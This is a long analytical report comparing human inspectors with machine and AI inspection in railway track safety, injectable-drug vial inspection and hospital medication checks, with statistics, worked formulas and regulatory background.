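In written testimony, Tony Cardwell, president of the track workers' union BMWED, said federal rules require inspectors to look for 23 kinds of track defect, six of which concern track geometry (Cardwell, 2025). Twelve senators listed some of the other 17 in a letter: broken ties (the beams that hold the rails in place), missing spikes, and obstructions that a train could hit (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2025). Larsen and Titus (2025), two senior Democrats on the House transport committee, add broken rails, drainage problems and washouts, where water has carried away the ground beneath the track.

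The union often says that machines can detect only 26% of track defects. That figure means six of the 23 defect categories in the rules, and it does not show how often each kind occurs. The gap looks wider in counts from the field. According to BMWED, in records that BNSF submitted before starting under the waiver, inspectors had found 7,142 defects, of which 156 concerned geometry. About 98% were therefore of other kinds, though each defect counts equally, whether it is a loose bolt or a broken rail.

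All 17 kinds are written down, so a railway could in principle buy a sensor or train a vision model for each. Track inspectors also describe several unwritten cues, which are harder to replace.

According to Roy Morrison, the union's safety director, an inspector who covers the same track twice a week knows it so well that he can sense when something has changed. Morrison says in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* that the inspector will often "spot a defect without even knowing what he's looking at yet". He then gets out of the truck and takes measurements to work out what is wrong. In Drury and Watson's terms, the inspector searches by noticing that something has changed, and uses the written standard only for the decision.

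This cue depends on a recent memory of the same place. Cutting inspections may therefore make each one less effective, because the inspector has to notice a week of changes instead of three or four days' worth. A camera could make the comparison more exactly by matching today's image against last week's, but its designers would have to decide which changes matter, because weeds, shadows and loose stones change all the time.

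The union says inspectors can also recognise combinations of small defects that might derail a train, even where a machine finds nothing over its limit. Cardwell told Congress that inspectors find problems before they become defects, while machines detect only defects. For example, an inspector may ask for a tie to be replaced because it has begun to split, even if it still holds its spikes and meets the rules.

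The evidence for these cues is testimony from people whose jobs are at stake. None of it shows how often a hunch leads to a real defect, or how often inspectors miss defects. The bridge inspectors in the Federal Highway Administration's study were also experienced, but they found very few of the weld cracks they were looking for.

The waiver could supply better evidence because railways must report the reason for each visual inspection, and "inspector initiated extra" is one of the categories. Matching those extra inspections with the defects found on them would show how often inspectors' suspicions were right. This method would miss hunches that inspectors follow up during scheduled patrols, so railways would need to ask inspectors for a short note on those too.

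### The railways' reply

The railways' main answer is that a machine can detect the effects of a rotten tie without seeing the tie itself. Ties and the stone beneath them (ballast) hold the rails in position, so when they fail, the rails move. "If they're not doing their job, the track geometry is not being maintained," Mike Rush of the railways' association said in The Hill's report. The machines also measure track under the weight of a train, which can reveal weaknesses that an inspector standing beside an empty track would not see.

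This argument works well for faults that gradually loosen the track. It works less well for a single missing bolt or a fallen tree, which may leave the geometry unchanged until a train arrives. It also supports the union's point about timing, because the rails move only after their support has begun to fail. The Association of American Railroads' *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* accepts that people are better at checking vegetation and switches.

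Railways have separate methods for some of the other faults. Norfolk Southern uses X-ray equipment to find decay inside ties before it reaches the surface. The rules still require special inspections after storms and floods, when most washouts and obstructions occur. Signal systems detect most broken rails by passing a current through the track. During the company's 18-month test, inspectors on their required patrols found no broken rails.

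That last result is weaker evidence against inspectors than it seems. Only a few rails broke during the test, and for 12 of the 18 months the required patrols took place only twice a month, so inspectors had little chance of reaching a break before something else detected it. Still, the company has a strong case on this point, because even a twice-weekly patrol is a poor defence against a fault that can appear suddenly.

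The railways also say that fewer required patrols will free inspectors to examine switches more carefully. The waiver does not require this, and a railway could employ fewer inspectors instead. Jared Cassity of the SMART-TD rail union expects that outcome, according to FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*.

Cassity also points out that railways could always run the machines more often without permission, and needed it only to reduce human inspections. Cardwell says the association opposed a 2024 proposal that would have required a few machine runs a year while keeping both weekly inspections. Proof that machines find more geometry defects therefore supports using them more. The case for removing a human inspection has to rest on the danger and lost track time it causes, and on how little it finds. Inspection trucks collide with trains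 and with cars at crossings, and Norfolk Southern calculates that going from two patrols a week to two a month would make room for roughly 8 to 18 more trains a month on a single-track line.

### The derailment at Joplin

On 25 September 2021, an Amtrak passenger train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, killing three people and injuring 49. Both sides cite the investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which examines major transport accidents in the United States.

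The NTSB's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 7 on BNSF Railway Track* attributes the accident to a combination of worn rail, a joint that sank under load, unstable ground and misaligned track. Eight years earlier, the board had recommended that the regulator require repairs when several defects together create a hazard, even if none of them breaks a rule alone. Inspectors say they make this kind of judgement. The waiver's limits cannot capture it, because a curve with four moderate problems is not counted unless one of its geometry measurements exceeds a limit.

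The board found that walking inspections are important for understanding the condition of track, and that the local inspector's workload had probably prevented a timely walking inspection in the area. In its full report, which Larsen and Titus quote, the board wrote that geometry machines "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track".

But the board also recommended more automation. It found that a vehicle/track interaction monitor, which senses how a vehicle responds to the track, could have identified the deteriorating track if a locomotive carrying one had crossed the curve that day. It asked for monitoring equipment on all main-line trains run by the largest freight railways and intercity passenger operators, and for certain alerts to slow traffic automatically until someone had inspected the track.

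Whether a timely walking inspection would have prevented the derailment depends on how fast the track was failing. If the misalignment grew over weeks, a careful inspector on foot had a good chance of finding it. If it appeared in the last day or two, a twice-weekly walking inspection could easily have happened too early to find it, and so could a monthly run by a geometry machine. A monitor on ordinary trains would have had the best chance, because it checks the track every time its train passes.

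Joplin therefore gives little support for replacing a second weekly patrol with a monthly geometry run, as the waiver allows. The board wanted inspectors to have time to walk the track and trains to monitor it between visits, but the waiver doesn't require either.

### The 2026 roll-out

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, BNSF's southern territory on 5 April, CSX on 1 July and BNSF's northern territory on 5 July. According to the union BMWED, the waiver by then covered nearly a third of the largest railways' track, and Union Pacific and BNSF confirmed they had cut visual inspections to one a week where it applied. Railways must file monthly reports, and BMWED has published counts from the early ones. The CSX figures come from BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026).

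| Railway | Period | Defects inspectors found | Defects machines found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific | First month | About 610 | 90 |
| BNSF South | First month | 2,560 | 157 |
| BNSF North | Before starting | 4,159 | 355 |
| CSX | April, before starting | 252 | 60 |

These counts mostly show that people and machines find different things, though the union presents them as evidence that inspectors do better. On CSX, inspectors covered 56,989 miles and found no geometry defects, while machines covered 26,730 miles and found 60. In terms of the two-checker formula, the overlap is small, which is the best argument for keeping both.

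CSX officials also said that inspectors could not find a third of the defects the machine reported when they went to verify them. Some of these must be false alarms. Others may be real defects that appear only under the weight of a train, so an inspector measuring unloaded track by hand would miss them.

BNSF's earlier records suggest that machines are not always better at finding geometry defects. Its machines found 719, of which ten were severe, while its inspectors found 156, of which at least 42 were severe. Inspectors checked the track much more often, so they may have found severe defects that developed between machine runs. They also cover places the machines may not, because the waiver exempts crossovers and diverging routes from the monthly machine run.

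Union Pacific's records submitted before the change list 645 defects found by inspectors, compared with about 610 in the first month after it, when fewer inspections were required. The difference is small enough to be chance. Most track defects remain until someone finds them, so less frequent inspection mainly means that trains run over each defect for longer. The similar counts therefore do not show that the second weekly inspection had been adding little.

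If inspections come every *T* days and each has a chance *p* of finding a given defect, the first inspection after the defect appears comes on average *T*/2 days later. The inspector then misses it an average of (1−*p*)/*p* times, and each miss costs another *T* days. The average delay is therefore:

T/2 + T(1−p)/p = T(1/p − 1/2)

| Chance that one inspection finds the defect | Two a week | One a week | Two a month |
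|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 days | 4 days | 9 days |
| 50% | 5 days | 11 days | 23 days |
| 10% | 33 days | 67 days | 144 days |

Halving the number of inspections doubles the delay in finding every kind of defect, and adds the most days for defects that are hardest to see. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats each inspection as independent, while an inspector who overlooked a defect last week is likely to overlook it again. An extra month could matter for a loosening joint, though it may not for a slowly rotting tie. By the same formula, a perfect machine that runs monthly finds a new geometry defect after 15 days on average.

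Union Pacific and BNSF also had gaps in their machine coverage during the first months, according to the union. The regulator had to check that the railways weren't reducing visual inspections on lines the machines had not covered.

Norfolk Southern joined on 2 August. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports two derailments since then on the company's line near Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 11 August and 23 October. The company says it has not reduced human inspections there and is using the machines in addition, so the derailments can't be blamed on fewer inspections. For the same reason, good results from that line would not show that reducing inspections is safe.

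### What the limits cannot show

The limits of 2.0 and 0.1 apply only to geometry measurements. If a year of weekly inspections allowed the number of missing bolts and cracked joints on a railway to double, its geometry rate could stay unchanged, and the railway would still be allowed to inspect less. The rate would rise only after the faults had moved the rails, and some faults can derail a train without moving the rails first.

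The limits are also loose for a railway with good track. CSX's machines found 0.22 defects per 100 miles in April, so its rate could rise almost ninefold before it had to restore inspections. CSX also reports all 40 of its subdivisions as a single group, which hides local problems. If each subdivision had the same mileage and 39 of them stayed at 0.22, the remaining one could reach about 70 defects per 100 miles before the group exceeded the limit of 2.0, provided that few were severe.

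Railways must also report the defects their inspectors find, but those numbers are hard to interpret once inspectors are looking less, because a fall could mean better track or poorer searching. The Federal Railroad Administration says it added a measure of the defects found by visual inspection when it allowed BNSF to expand its first programme in 2021. The new waiver sets no limit on the number of these defects. A simple cap would be counterproductive anyway, because a railway could stay under it by searching less thoroughly.

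Derailments are the most important outcome, and railways must report every one on waiver track within 24 hours, but there are too few to give an early warning. Defective track caused 382 reportable derailments nationwide in 2020. If a third of these happened on waiver track, the yearly count would typically vary by about 11 in either direction by chance alone, so a 10% increase, or about 13 derailments, would be hard to recognise.

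Separate inspectors whose effort stays constant could reveal a rise in other defects. Their role would be similar to that of the second radiologist who might read a sample of mammograms in New South Wales. The regulator has such inspectors, and it may suspend the waiver for any railway whose reports differ significantly from theirs, but it has not committed to inspecting a fixed sample. If it did, and also sampled similar lines still on the old schedule, it could separate the effect of fewer inspections from the effects of weather or traffic.

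Some members of Congress want to end the experiment. In May 2026, *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) proposed restoring two visual inspections a week on most main lines and forbidding waivers for any method that fails to detect every recognised kind of defect. No single method could meet that standard and, judging by the 60 geometry defects on CSX, human inspectors couldn't either.

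### Returning to human inspection

The rule that returns a railway to two inspections a week is the waiver's main safeguard, and other procedures could copy it. The rule takes effect within days, and the regulator does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. It also gives a railway a reason to repair its track before the machine measures it.

Returning to more human inspection is an odd remedy for poor track geometry, though, because geometry defects are what inspectors in trucks are worst at finding. In BNSF's tests, manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while machines combined with fewer human inspections found 4.54, according to The Hill. The agency treats a high defect count as a sign of poor track maintenance, in which case other faults are probably increasing too. More machine runs would be a more direct response, and the waiver could require them as well as more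 human inspection.

The safeguard also works only if the railway still has inspectors to carry out the extra patrols. At 15 miles an hour, the speed Norfolk Southern assumes in its calculations, covering CSX's 3,000 route miles once more each week would take 200 hours of driving, or only five full-time inspectors. Stops, waits for passing trains and lines with several tracks would raise that number considerably. The railway would also need qualified inspectors across 40 subdivisions at once, because the whole group would revert in the same week. At Joplin, one inspector already had too much work to walk the track on time.

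A railway can bring back the second patrol within a week, but an inspector new to a line will take longer to learn what it normally looks like. If Morrison is right about how inspectors find faults, the railway should keep the same people on the same track while the machines are working well, and have them walk parts of it regularly.

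## Inspecting injectable medicines: proving a machine equal to the eye

Before a maker of injectable medicines can replace human inspectors with a machine, it must show that the machine detects known defects at least as well as they do. This rule is stricter than the one for American railways, which did not have to show that their machines find everything a track inspector finds. The drug industry has had a method for comparing machines with human inspectors since 1980. It works well for known defects, but it can't show what will happen when a new kind of defect appears.

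### What inspectors look for

A particle in an injected drug can cause inflammation or a blood clot, and a cracked vial or loose seal can let in microbes. Such a defect may affect only one container, so testing a sample can't rule it out. Manufacturers therefore have to inspect every container after filling and closing it, as Mahler, Folzer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects*.

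Mahler and colleagues class a defect as critical if it could endanger the patient or the drug's sterility, as a crack beside the liquid could. A major defect can change the drug's contents or how well the container works, and a minor one does neither. Companies disagree about how to class particles. In a survey of 13 manufacturers, five classed every visible particle as critical, five classed every one as major, and three used both classes.

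IPA's *Visual Inspection of Sterile Products* (2021), guidance from an Indian industry group, defines particulate matter as mobile undissolved particles "other than gas bubbles". Bubbles are harmless but move through the liquid much like particles, so the two are hard for people to tell apart and harder for cameras.

The industry guide *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) describes how people inspect containers by eye. Under a bright lamp, the inspector gently turns the container to swirl up any particles without making bubbles. The inspector looks for about five seconds against a white background, where dark particles stand out, then five more against a black background, where pale particles are easier to see. The guide recommends a break of at least five minutes after every 30 minutes, and no more than four hours of inspection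 a day. At ten seconds each, one person could inspect at most 1,440 containers a day, so a batch of 100,000 would take about 70 working days.

People and cameras are both poor at finding very fine leaks. John Shabushnig, a specialist in visual inspection, told PharmTech that dedicated leak detectors, which use high voltage or a vacuum, are more sensitive than either and reject fewer intact containers.

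### The Knapp method, step by step

An inspector may reject a vial with a small particle in the morning and pass the same vial in the afternoon. To account for this inconsistency, Knapp and Kushner (1980), in *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures*, introduced a method that assigns each container a probability of detection instead of a yes-or-no answer.

La Vague's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug company LEO Pharma used the method at its factory in Vernouillet, France. Staff made a test kit in which 10% of the containers held a particle and the rest were sound. The particles varied in size and were types that staff knew from production, including glass, steel, rubber, plastic and fibres.

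Five inspectors each checked the whole kit ten times, giving 50 results per container. If they rejected a container 40 times, its probability of detection was 80%. Containers they rejected at least 70% of the time formed the reject zone, those they rejected less than 30% of the time formed the acceptance zone, and the rest formed the grey zone.

The machine then inspected the kit 50 times. Its software stayed the same, but the contents of a container move differently on each run, so the machine also caught some defects only part of the time. LEO Pharma averaged the machine's detection rates over the containers in the reject zone and compared the result with the inspectors' average for the same containers. The machine passes if its average is at least as high.

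The table works through an invented kit with eight defective containers. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Invented container | People reject it | Zone | Machine rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large glass fragment | 100% | Reject | 100% |
| B: steel particle | 96% | Reject | 100% |
| C: large rubber fragment | 90% | Reject | 100% |
| D: long fibre | 84% | Reject | 62% |
| E: small glass fragment | 80% | Reject | 96% |
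| F: small rubber fragment | 60% | Grey | 20% |
| G: short fibre | 50% | Grey | 10% |
| H: tiny glass fragment | 20% | Accept | 80% |

Only containers A to E count. People average (100 + 96 + 90 + 84 + 80)/5 = 90%, and the machine averages (100 + 100 + 100 + 62 + 96)/5 = 91.6%, so the machine passes.

The machine passes despite being much worse than people at finding fibres. If long fibres made up half of the reject-zone defects in production, and the other four types made up equal shares of the rest, people would catch 88% of all these defects and the machine about 80%. Posset and colleagues recommend comparing people and machines within each category of defect, and this machine would fail that comparison on fibres. The manufacturer has to define the categories before the test, because a single category called "particles" would again hide the machine's weakness on fibres.

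The machine could also miss F and G every time and still pass, although people catch them more than half the time. Over all eight containers, people average 72.5% and the machine 71%.

### Which side the test favours

For known defects, the Knapp method probably favours people over machines. One container in ten is defective in the kit, but in production it may be one in a hundred or fewer. Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Inspectors also know they are being tested, and Posset and colleagues doubt that any examination can reproduce end-of-shift fatigue, because nerves keep people alert. A machine that only equals people on the kit may therefore outperform them on the same defects in production.

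Chance gives people another small advantage. A container that they would catch 68% of the time in the long run may score 72% in the test, which puts it in the reject zone with a score that is too high. The machine doesn't get this advantage because its scores weren't used to choose the containers. The effect is small with 50 inspections of each container, but larger with ten.

More runs make the comparison more precise. La Vague describes tables by Knapp and Abramson that give a constant, which the manufacturer divides by the number of containers in the reject zone to get the number of runs needed. If people and the machine both average 88%, the constant is 914, so a kit with 80 such containers needs 12 runs and one with 30 needs 31. But the 4,000 results from running 80 containers through a machine 50 times are all about those 80 containers, so they give no information about a defect that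 none of them has.

### Bubbles and false rejects

Many inspection machines spin a container and then stop it. The liquid keeps swirling and carries loose particles, while scratches on the glass stay still, so software can compare successive images to look for movement. In older systems, programmers write the rules for rejecting a container, such as how large a moving spot must be.

Bubbles also move, and LEO Pharma's product normally contains some during inspection, so the machine could reject a defective container because of a bubble and the test would wrongly count the particle as detected. Staff checked the saved images to confirm that the machine had detected the particle. The first tests produced about 4,000 image sequences, and checking them was so slow that the company looked for a way to justify fewer runs.

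Posset and colleagues describe a simple remedy, a "grey channel" for containers with unclear results. The factory sets these containers aside until the bubbles have gone, then inspects them again.

Jorge Delgado, a scientific director at the drug company Amgen, says in Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025) that by some estimates conventional machines reject up to 20% of good products, and sometimes more. They mistake bubbles for particles and glare for cracks. In a batch of 100,000 containers with 1% defective, a machine that rejected 20% of the good ones would throw away 19,800 of them to catch at most 1,000 bad ones.

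Deep learning replaces some of the written rules with a model that learns from labelled images. According to Delgado, it can distinguish glass from bubbles and cracks from glare, so a factory can catch more defects and reject fewer good containers. Delgado bases this on Amgen's experience and gives no miss rates. Amgen's scientists see deep learning as an addition to conventional rules, which still work well for simple tasks such as checking a solution's colour. Posset and colleagues, writing seven months later, still state that camera systems cannot distinguish particles from bubbles. That is probably true of most machines now in factories, but not of the newer ones if Delgado is right.

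Reducing false rejects can make a machine miss new kinds of defects. In *Hard Lessons In Parenteral Automatic Visual Inspection*, an interview about work at AstraZeneca, Pathak (2025) suggests building a library of images of real defects and rejecting containers that match it. This would stop a machine from rejecting vials for harmless glare, but it would also pass a new defect that resembles nothing in the library. A crude rule that rejects anything odd might have caught that defect. If a deep learning model can overrule the older rules, a factory that counts only false rejects and known defects won't notice when new ones get through.

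A factory could instead train a model only on containers without defects and have it reject whatever looks different. Such a model has a better chance of catching new defects, but it may also reject good drugs whenever the glass changes.

### When the container changes

Vials of the same nominal size can differ slightly between glass factories, in the curve of the neck or the thickness of the glass near the base. Pathak found that human inspectors couldn't see these differences, but sensitive cameras detected them and rejected too many good vials as a result. The defective vials in the test kit should therefore come from the same glass factory as the vials in production.

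AstraZeneca's problem began when it put 1.5 ml of a thin liquid into 10 ml vials because smaller ones were in short supply. When the machine spun a vial, the liquid climbed the wall, out of view of the sensors meant to detect particles. Engineers switched to more sensitive cameras, which also picked up flaws in the glass. Many of these were scratches from vial cartons sliding in transit. Foam blocks on the pallets reduced the scratches, and the company roughly halved its false rejects.

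People re-inspected the vials that the machine had rejected. This saves good vials, but a vial with a defect that only the machine can detect will then count as a false reject and may go to a patient. Arbitrators in the London breast screening study similarly dismissed many of the model's correct flags. Posset and colleagues advise against re-inspecting rejected containers, except those in the grey channel.

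A French hospital test shows that changing the container can badly affect a machine's performance. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024) tested three trained technicians in Lyon against a machine that spins each vial and compares 40 images. The machine inspected each of 16 vials 30 times.

| | 50 ml vials | 10 ml vials |
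|---|---|---|
| Machine's misses | 23% | 95% |
| Machine's false alarms | 22% | 42% |
| Technicians' misses and false alarms | 0% | 0% |

In the larger vials, the machine caught every glass and rubber fragment and missed only fibres, but in the smaller ones it missed every glass and rubber fragment on all 30 runs. Jambon and colleagues suspect that the swirling liquid was sometimes outside the camera's view, as happened at AstraZeneca. The machine's detection rate over all defective vials was about 41%. The abstract gives the overall rate as 28%, but that is the rate for fibres.

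The test included only five defective vials of each size, and repeated runs do not make up for the small sample. The technicians had trained on the collection from which the test vials came, so their perfect score probably overstates their skill. The machine compared images for movement, so the results provide little evidence about deep learning. They do support Posset and colleagues' advice to test a machine separately for each product.

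### Defects missing from the kit

Posset and colleagues want a test kit to contain all known defects, and they want manufacturers to add new ones after identifying them. The kit therefore can't test whether a machine detects a new defect until someone has identified it. Mahler and colleagues similarly say that defect libraries typically grow during commercial production, especially for new types of container.

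Jambon and colleagues report that the Lyon machine failed to detect the liquid level in empty vials and could not detect defects on the surface or wall of a container. A person would notice an empty vial without being told to look for one. A machine with these weaknesses could still pass a Knapp test on particles, because the test kit would contain no empty or damaged containers.

People can also miss new defects, just as the radiologists overlooked the gorilla. An inspector who has spent years looking for specks may not notice an unusual tint. But an inspector can reject a container that looks wrong without knowing why, while a model trained on a fixed list of defects has no category for such a container.

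A manufacturer could measure the difference by leaving one known type of defect, such as fibres, out of a model's training images and then testing the model on that type, repeating this for each type. Inspectors who had not trained on that type could take the same test. The results would show how well the model and the inspectors detect unfamiliar defects, which a standard Knapp test does not measure, but they would not cover every defect that might appear.

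### The human sample after the machine

Manufacturers have a second safeguard that BreastScreen NSW and the American railways could copy. After the machine has inspected a batch, people check a random sample of the containers it accepted. The batch fails if the sample contains any critical defect or too many lesser ones. Posset and colleagues suggest tracking these results from batch to batch as continuous evidence of how well the machine is working.

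People decide for themselves what to reject in the sample, so they can find a defect that the machine's designers never listed. How soon they find it depends on how common it is. Suppose a machine misses every example of a new defect, and people inspect 500 containers from each batch of 100,000, with an 80% chance of recognising the defect when they see it.

| How common the defect is | Chance that the sample reveals it in one batch | Average number of batches until someone finds it |
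|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 25 |

In the rarer case, about 240 defective containers could have left the factory in earlier batches. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a new defect only if the defect is common.

Under the usual sampling tables, a batch can pass with up to seven major defects in a sample of 500. Posset and colleagues therefore say that staff must identify every particle they find in the sample and investigate the origin of any that did not come from the manufacturing process.

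If the batch fails, the factory may inspect all of it again, but Posset and colleagues warn that a machine that missed certain defects once will probably miss them again. People may therefore have to do the second inspection.

Factories also run a smaller test kit through the machine before and after each batch. The kit may contain only obvious defects, such as large particles and cracked or empty containers, so it would reveal a broken camera but might not reveal a gradual loss of sensitivity to small particles.

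### The rules in Europe and the United States

Under Annex 1 of the European Union's manufacturing rules, which covers sterile drugs and their inspection, manufacturers should schedule inspectors' work and rest to limit distraction. Pharmacopoeias, the official books of drug standards, set out the manual method. Chapter <790> of the US book and chapter 2.9.20 of the European one are similar but not identical, according to Mahler and colleagues, and each has a companion chapter of non-binding advice (<1790> and 5.17.2). Manual inspection remains the reference method in all of them, according to BioPharm International, so machines have to match human performance even where it is poor.

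The US FDA has issued draft guidance on AI in drug manufacture. As Delgado describes it, a company defines what a model is for, assesses the risk and then gathers evidence that the model is good enough for that use.

The European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of drug inspectorates, published a more specific draft in July 2025. The draft, *Annex 22*, would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer would have to know how well that process works. A manufacturer that has run a Knapp test knows this, at least for the defects in its test kit.

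The draft also calls for test data that cover "all common and rare variations" in the model's intended use. This would force manufacturers to look harder for unusual cases, though they can't include defects they haven't thought of. The final test would generally have to use containers that were not used in training. Otherwise a model might learn to recognise a particular vial in the kit, perhaps by a scratch on its glass, and appear to have found the particle inside.

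Several other provisions address problems factories have already had. Reviewers would check which features led to the model's decisions, as LEO Pharma's staff did when they separated particles from bubbles. A model with low confidence could return "undecided", which would work like the grey channel. Manufacturers would also monitor changes in the images and in the equipment, such as failing lights. These measures help with a new defect only if it makes the image look unlike those the model was trained on, and a small flake of an unknown material may change very little of the image.

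Monitoring can still reveal errors that no single result would. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a model that rated the risk of written incident reports at a drug company. Staff approved its ratings one by one, and each looked reasonable. They noticed only after comparing several months of results that the model had never rated an incident at one site as high risk. It had trained on reports from a different kind of factory.

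The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the text was still a draft on 4 November 2026. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final version to the Commission.

As drafted, Annex 22 would allow only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. A fixed classifier could inspect vials, but a vision-language model could not, because the draft says that generative AI should not make decisions that directly affect patient safety or product quality. This would prevent factories from using a model they could ask about defects nobody had listed, but it would also remove a source of errors that vary from one run to the next and are hard to test for.

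The exclusion of generative models may not last. Many respondents to the consultation favoured allowing them, and the agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to discuss what safeguards the models would need. The workshop's programme, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, includes the question of whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards.

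## Checking drugs and surgical items by camera in hospitals

Hospital staff have to confirm that a vial holds the drug they want. Pharmacists make a similar check on pills, and surgical teams count sponges and instruments to make sure none are left inside the patient. These checks have more definite answers than a mammogram does, because they depend on whether two labels match or a count is correct.

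With most of the camera systems that researchers have tried here, a person still does the original check and may catch an error that the model misses. If the model replaced that check, the error would reach the patient unless a later step caught it.

### The right drug in the syringe

An anaesthetist draws a drug from a labelled vial into a syringe with its own label. The written procedure requires them to check that the labels match, and some hospitals also require a barcode scan. A vial swap occurs when someone picks up the wrong vial or puts the wrong label on the syringe. NBC DFW reported in 2025 that vial swaps make up about 20% of medication errors.

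*A new set of eyes*, a research team's account of its own camera system, describes a survey of 109 anaesthesia providers. The median respondent reported scanning or writing down a drug's label only 20% of the time.

The team published its results in October 2024. Clinicians wore a camera on a head strap, and a model identified the drugs in the vial and syringe they were holding and compared the two. The researchers trained the model on high-resolution videos of 13 providers, filmed over 55 days in 17 operating rooms at two hospitals. Fingers often cover part of a label, so the model relies on cues such as the size and shape of the vial and syringe, the colour of the vial's cap and the size of the print, rather than reading the text.

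The team reported that the model detected drug swaps with a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 98.8% across 418 draw-ups. They filmed the swaps in a simulated operating room because they could not let clinicians make mistakes with real patients. The model analysed recordings and did not issue warnings, so the study shows that it can recognise a swap but not that a warning would prevent one.

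A warning would usually come in time. Across 212 drug deliveries, the team measured an average of 9.9 seconds between picking up the syringe and giving the drug. The shortest gap was two seconds, which leaves little time to hear a warning and stop.

The camera checks only that two labels agree. If someone takes the wrong vial and then labels the syringe to match it, the camera detects no mismatch, but a clinician who knows why the patient needs the drug may notice. Clinicians can also see how much liquid is in the syringe and whether it looks right. NBC DFW reports that a 75-year-old woman at Vanderbilt University Medical Center died after an injection of vecuronium, a paralysing drug, instead of the sedative Versed. Vecuronium normally comes as a powder that has to be dissolved, while Versed is a liquid, so preparing the drug offered a clue that a label check does not cover. She died despite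 this clue, which shows how easily people also overlook such things.

The model's reliance on appearance is also a weakness. If a hospital changes supplier, the same drug may come with a different cap, which could mislead the model even though the label still names the drug.

In May 2025, the device still needed FDA clearance. Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues (2026) built a cheaper device in Uganda, which they describe in *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection*. Its parts cost about $100, and it sounds a buzzer when it detects a mismatch. Clinicians wore it during live care in eight surgical sessions at a Ugandan hospital and found it comfortable, but the researchers did not measure how many errors it caught or how many false alarms it raised. It runs a small model on a very cheap computer, so the 2024 results are weak evidence about its accuracy.

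### The right pill in the bottle

Before a pharmacy hands over a prescription, a pharmacist compares the pills in the bottle with the drug on the label. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports that pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their time on such checks, and that dispensing errors still affect 1.5% of prescriptions.

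A pharmacist holding the bottle can shake it, turn a pill over to read its imprint, and notice a broken tablet or a different pill further down. The University of Michigan's model identifies the drug from a photograph of the pills in the bottle and is right about 98.5% of the time. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, an earlier study of the model, notes that research is still needed on how accurately people check a photograph instead of the bottle. The Michigan experiments also used photographs, so they don't measure what a pharmacist gains from handling the pills.

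In the trial by Lester and colleagues, 30 pharmacists each did 200 simulated checks online, half with the model's advice. All the pharmacists saw tick boxes showing whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched, and half also saw a histogram of the model's confidence. The researchers chose images so that the advice was wrong 21% of the time, because at the model's normal accuracy the pharmacists would have seen too few errors to study.

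The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision.

| Pill and advice | No advice | Tick boxes | Tick boxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, model rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, model approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, model approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, model rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Good advice helped a great deal. Without it, pharmacists missed 18.8% of the wrong pills, and with it they missed 8.2% or 3.9%.

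Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protects pharmacists when the model approves a wrong pill, but the evidence is weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the percentages represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. The checks without advice also used different images, so small differences from that column are hard to interpret.

In a real pharmacy, the advice would be wrong much less often than in the trial. If the model approved 1.5% of wrong pills and pharmacists responded to its advice as they did in the trial, they would miss about 8% of wrong pills with the tick boxes and 4% with the histogram, compared with 19% on their own.

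The model might approve more than 1.5% of the wrong pills that pharmacies actually dispense, because both people and models easily confuse some pills. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93% of the model's errors in its image set were between pills of the same colour and shape. But even if the model approved 20% of wrong pills, pharmacists would miss 11% with the tick boxes and 6% with the histogram. These figures suggest that the model is worthwhile as an added check, though nobody has yet tested it in a working pharmacy.

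### False alarms when errors are rare

Even a specificity of 98.8% produces many false alarms, because almost every draw-up is correct. *A new set of eyes* reports that 5% to 10% of all drugs are given in error. If a fifth of those errors are vial swaps, at least one draw-up in 100 is a swap. An anaesthetist who draws up ten drugs a day would then make a swap every two weeks, which seems too often. One in 1,000, or a swap every 100 working days, is a more realistic assumption.

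The table gives the expected warnings in 10,000 draw-ups at the reported sensitivity and specificity.

| Swaps | True warnings | False alarms | False alarms per true warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 100 | 119 | 1.2 |
| 10 | About 10 | 120 | 12 |
| 1 | About 1 | 120 | 120 |

If one draw-up in 1,000 involves a swap, there are 12 false alarms for each true warning. An anaesthetist who does ten draw-ups a day would get a false alarm about every eight working days. These estimates are rough because the 98.8% specificity is based on at most five false alarms in a test of 418 draw-ups.

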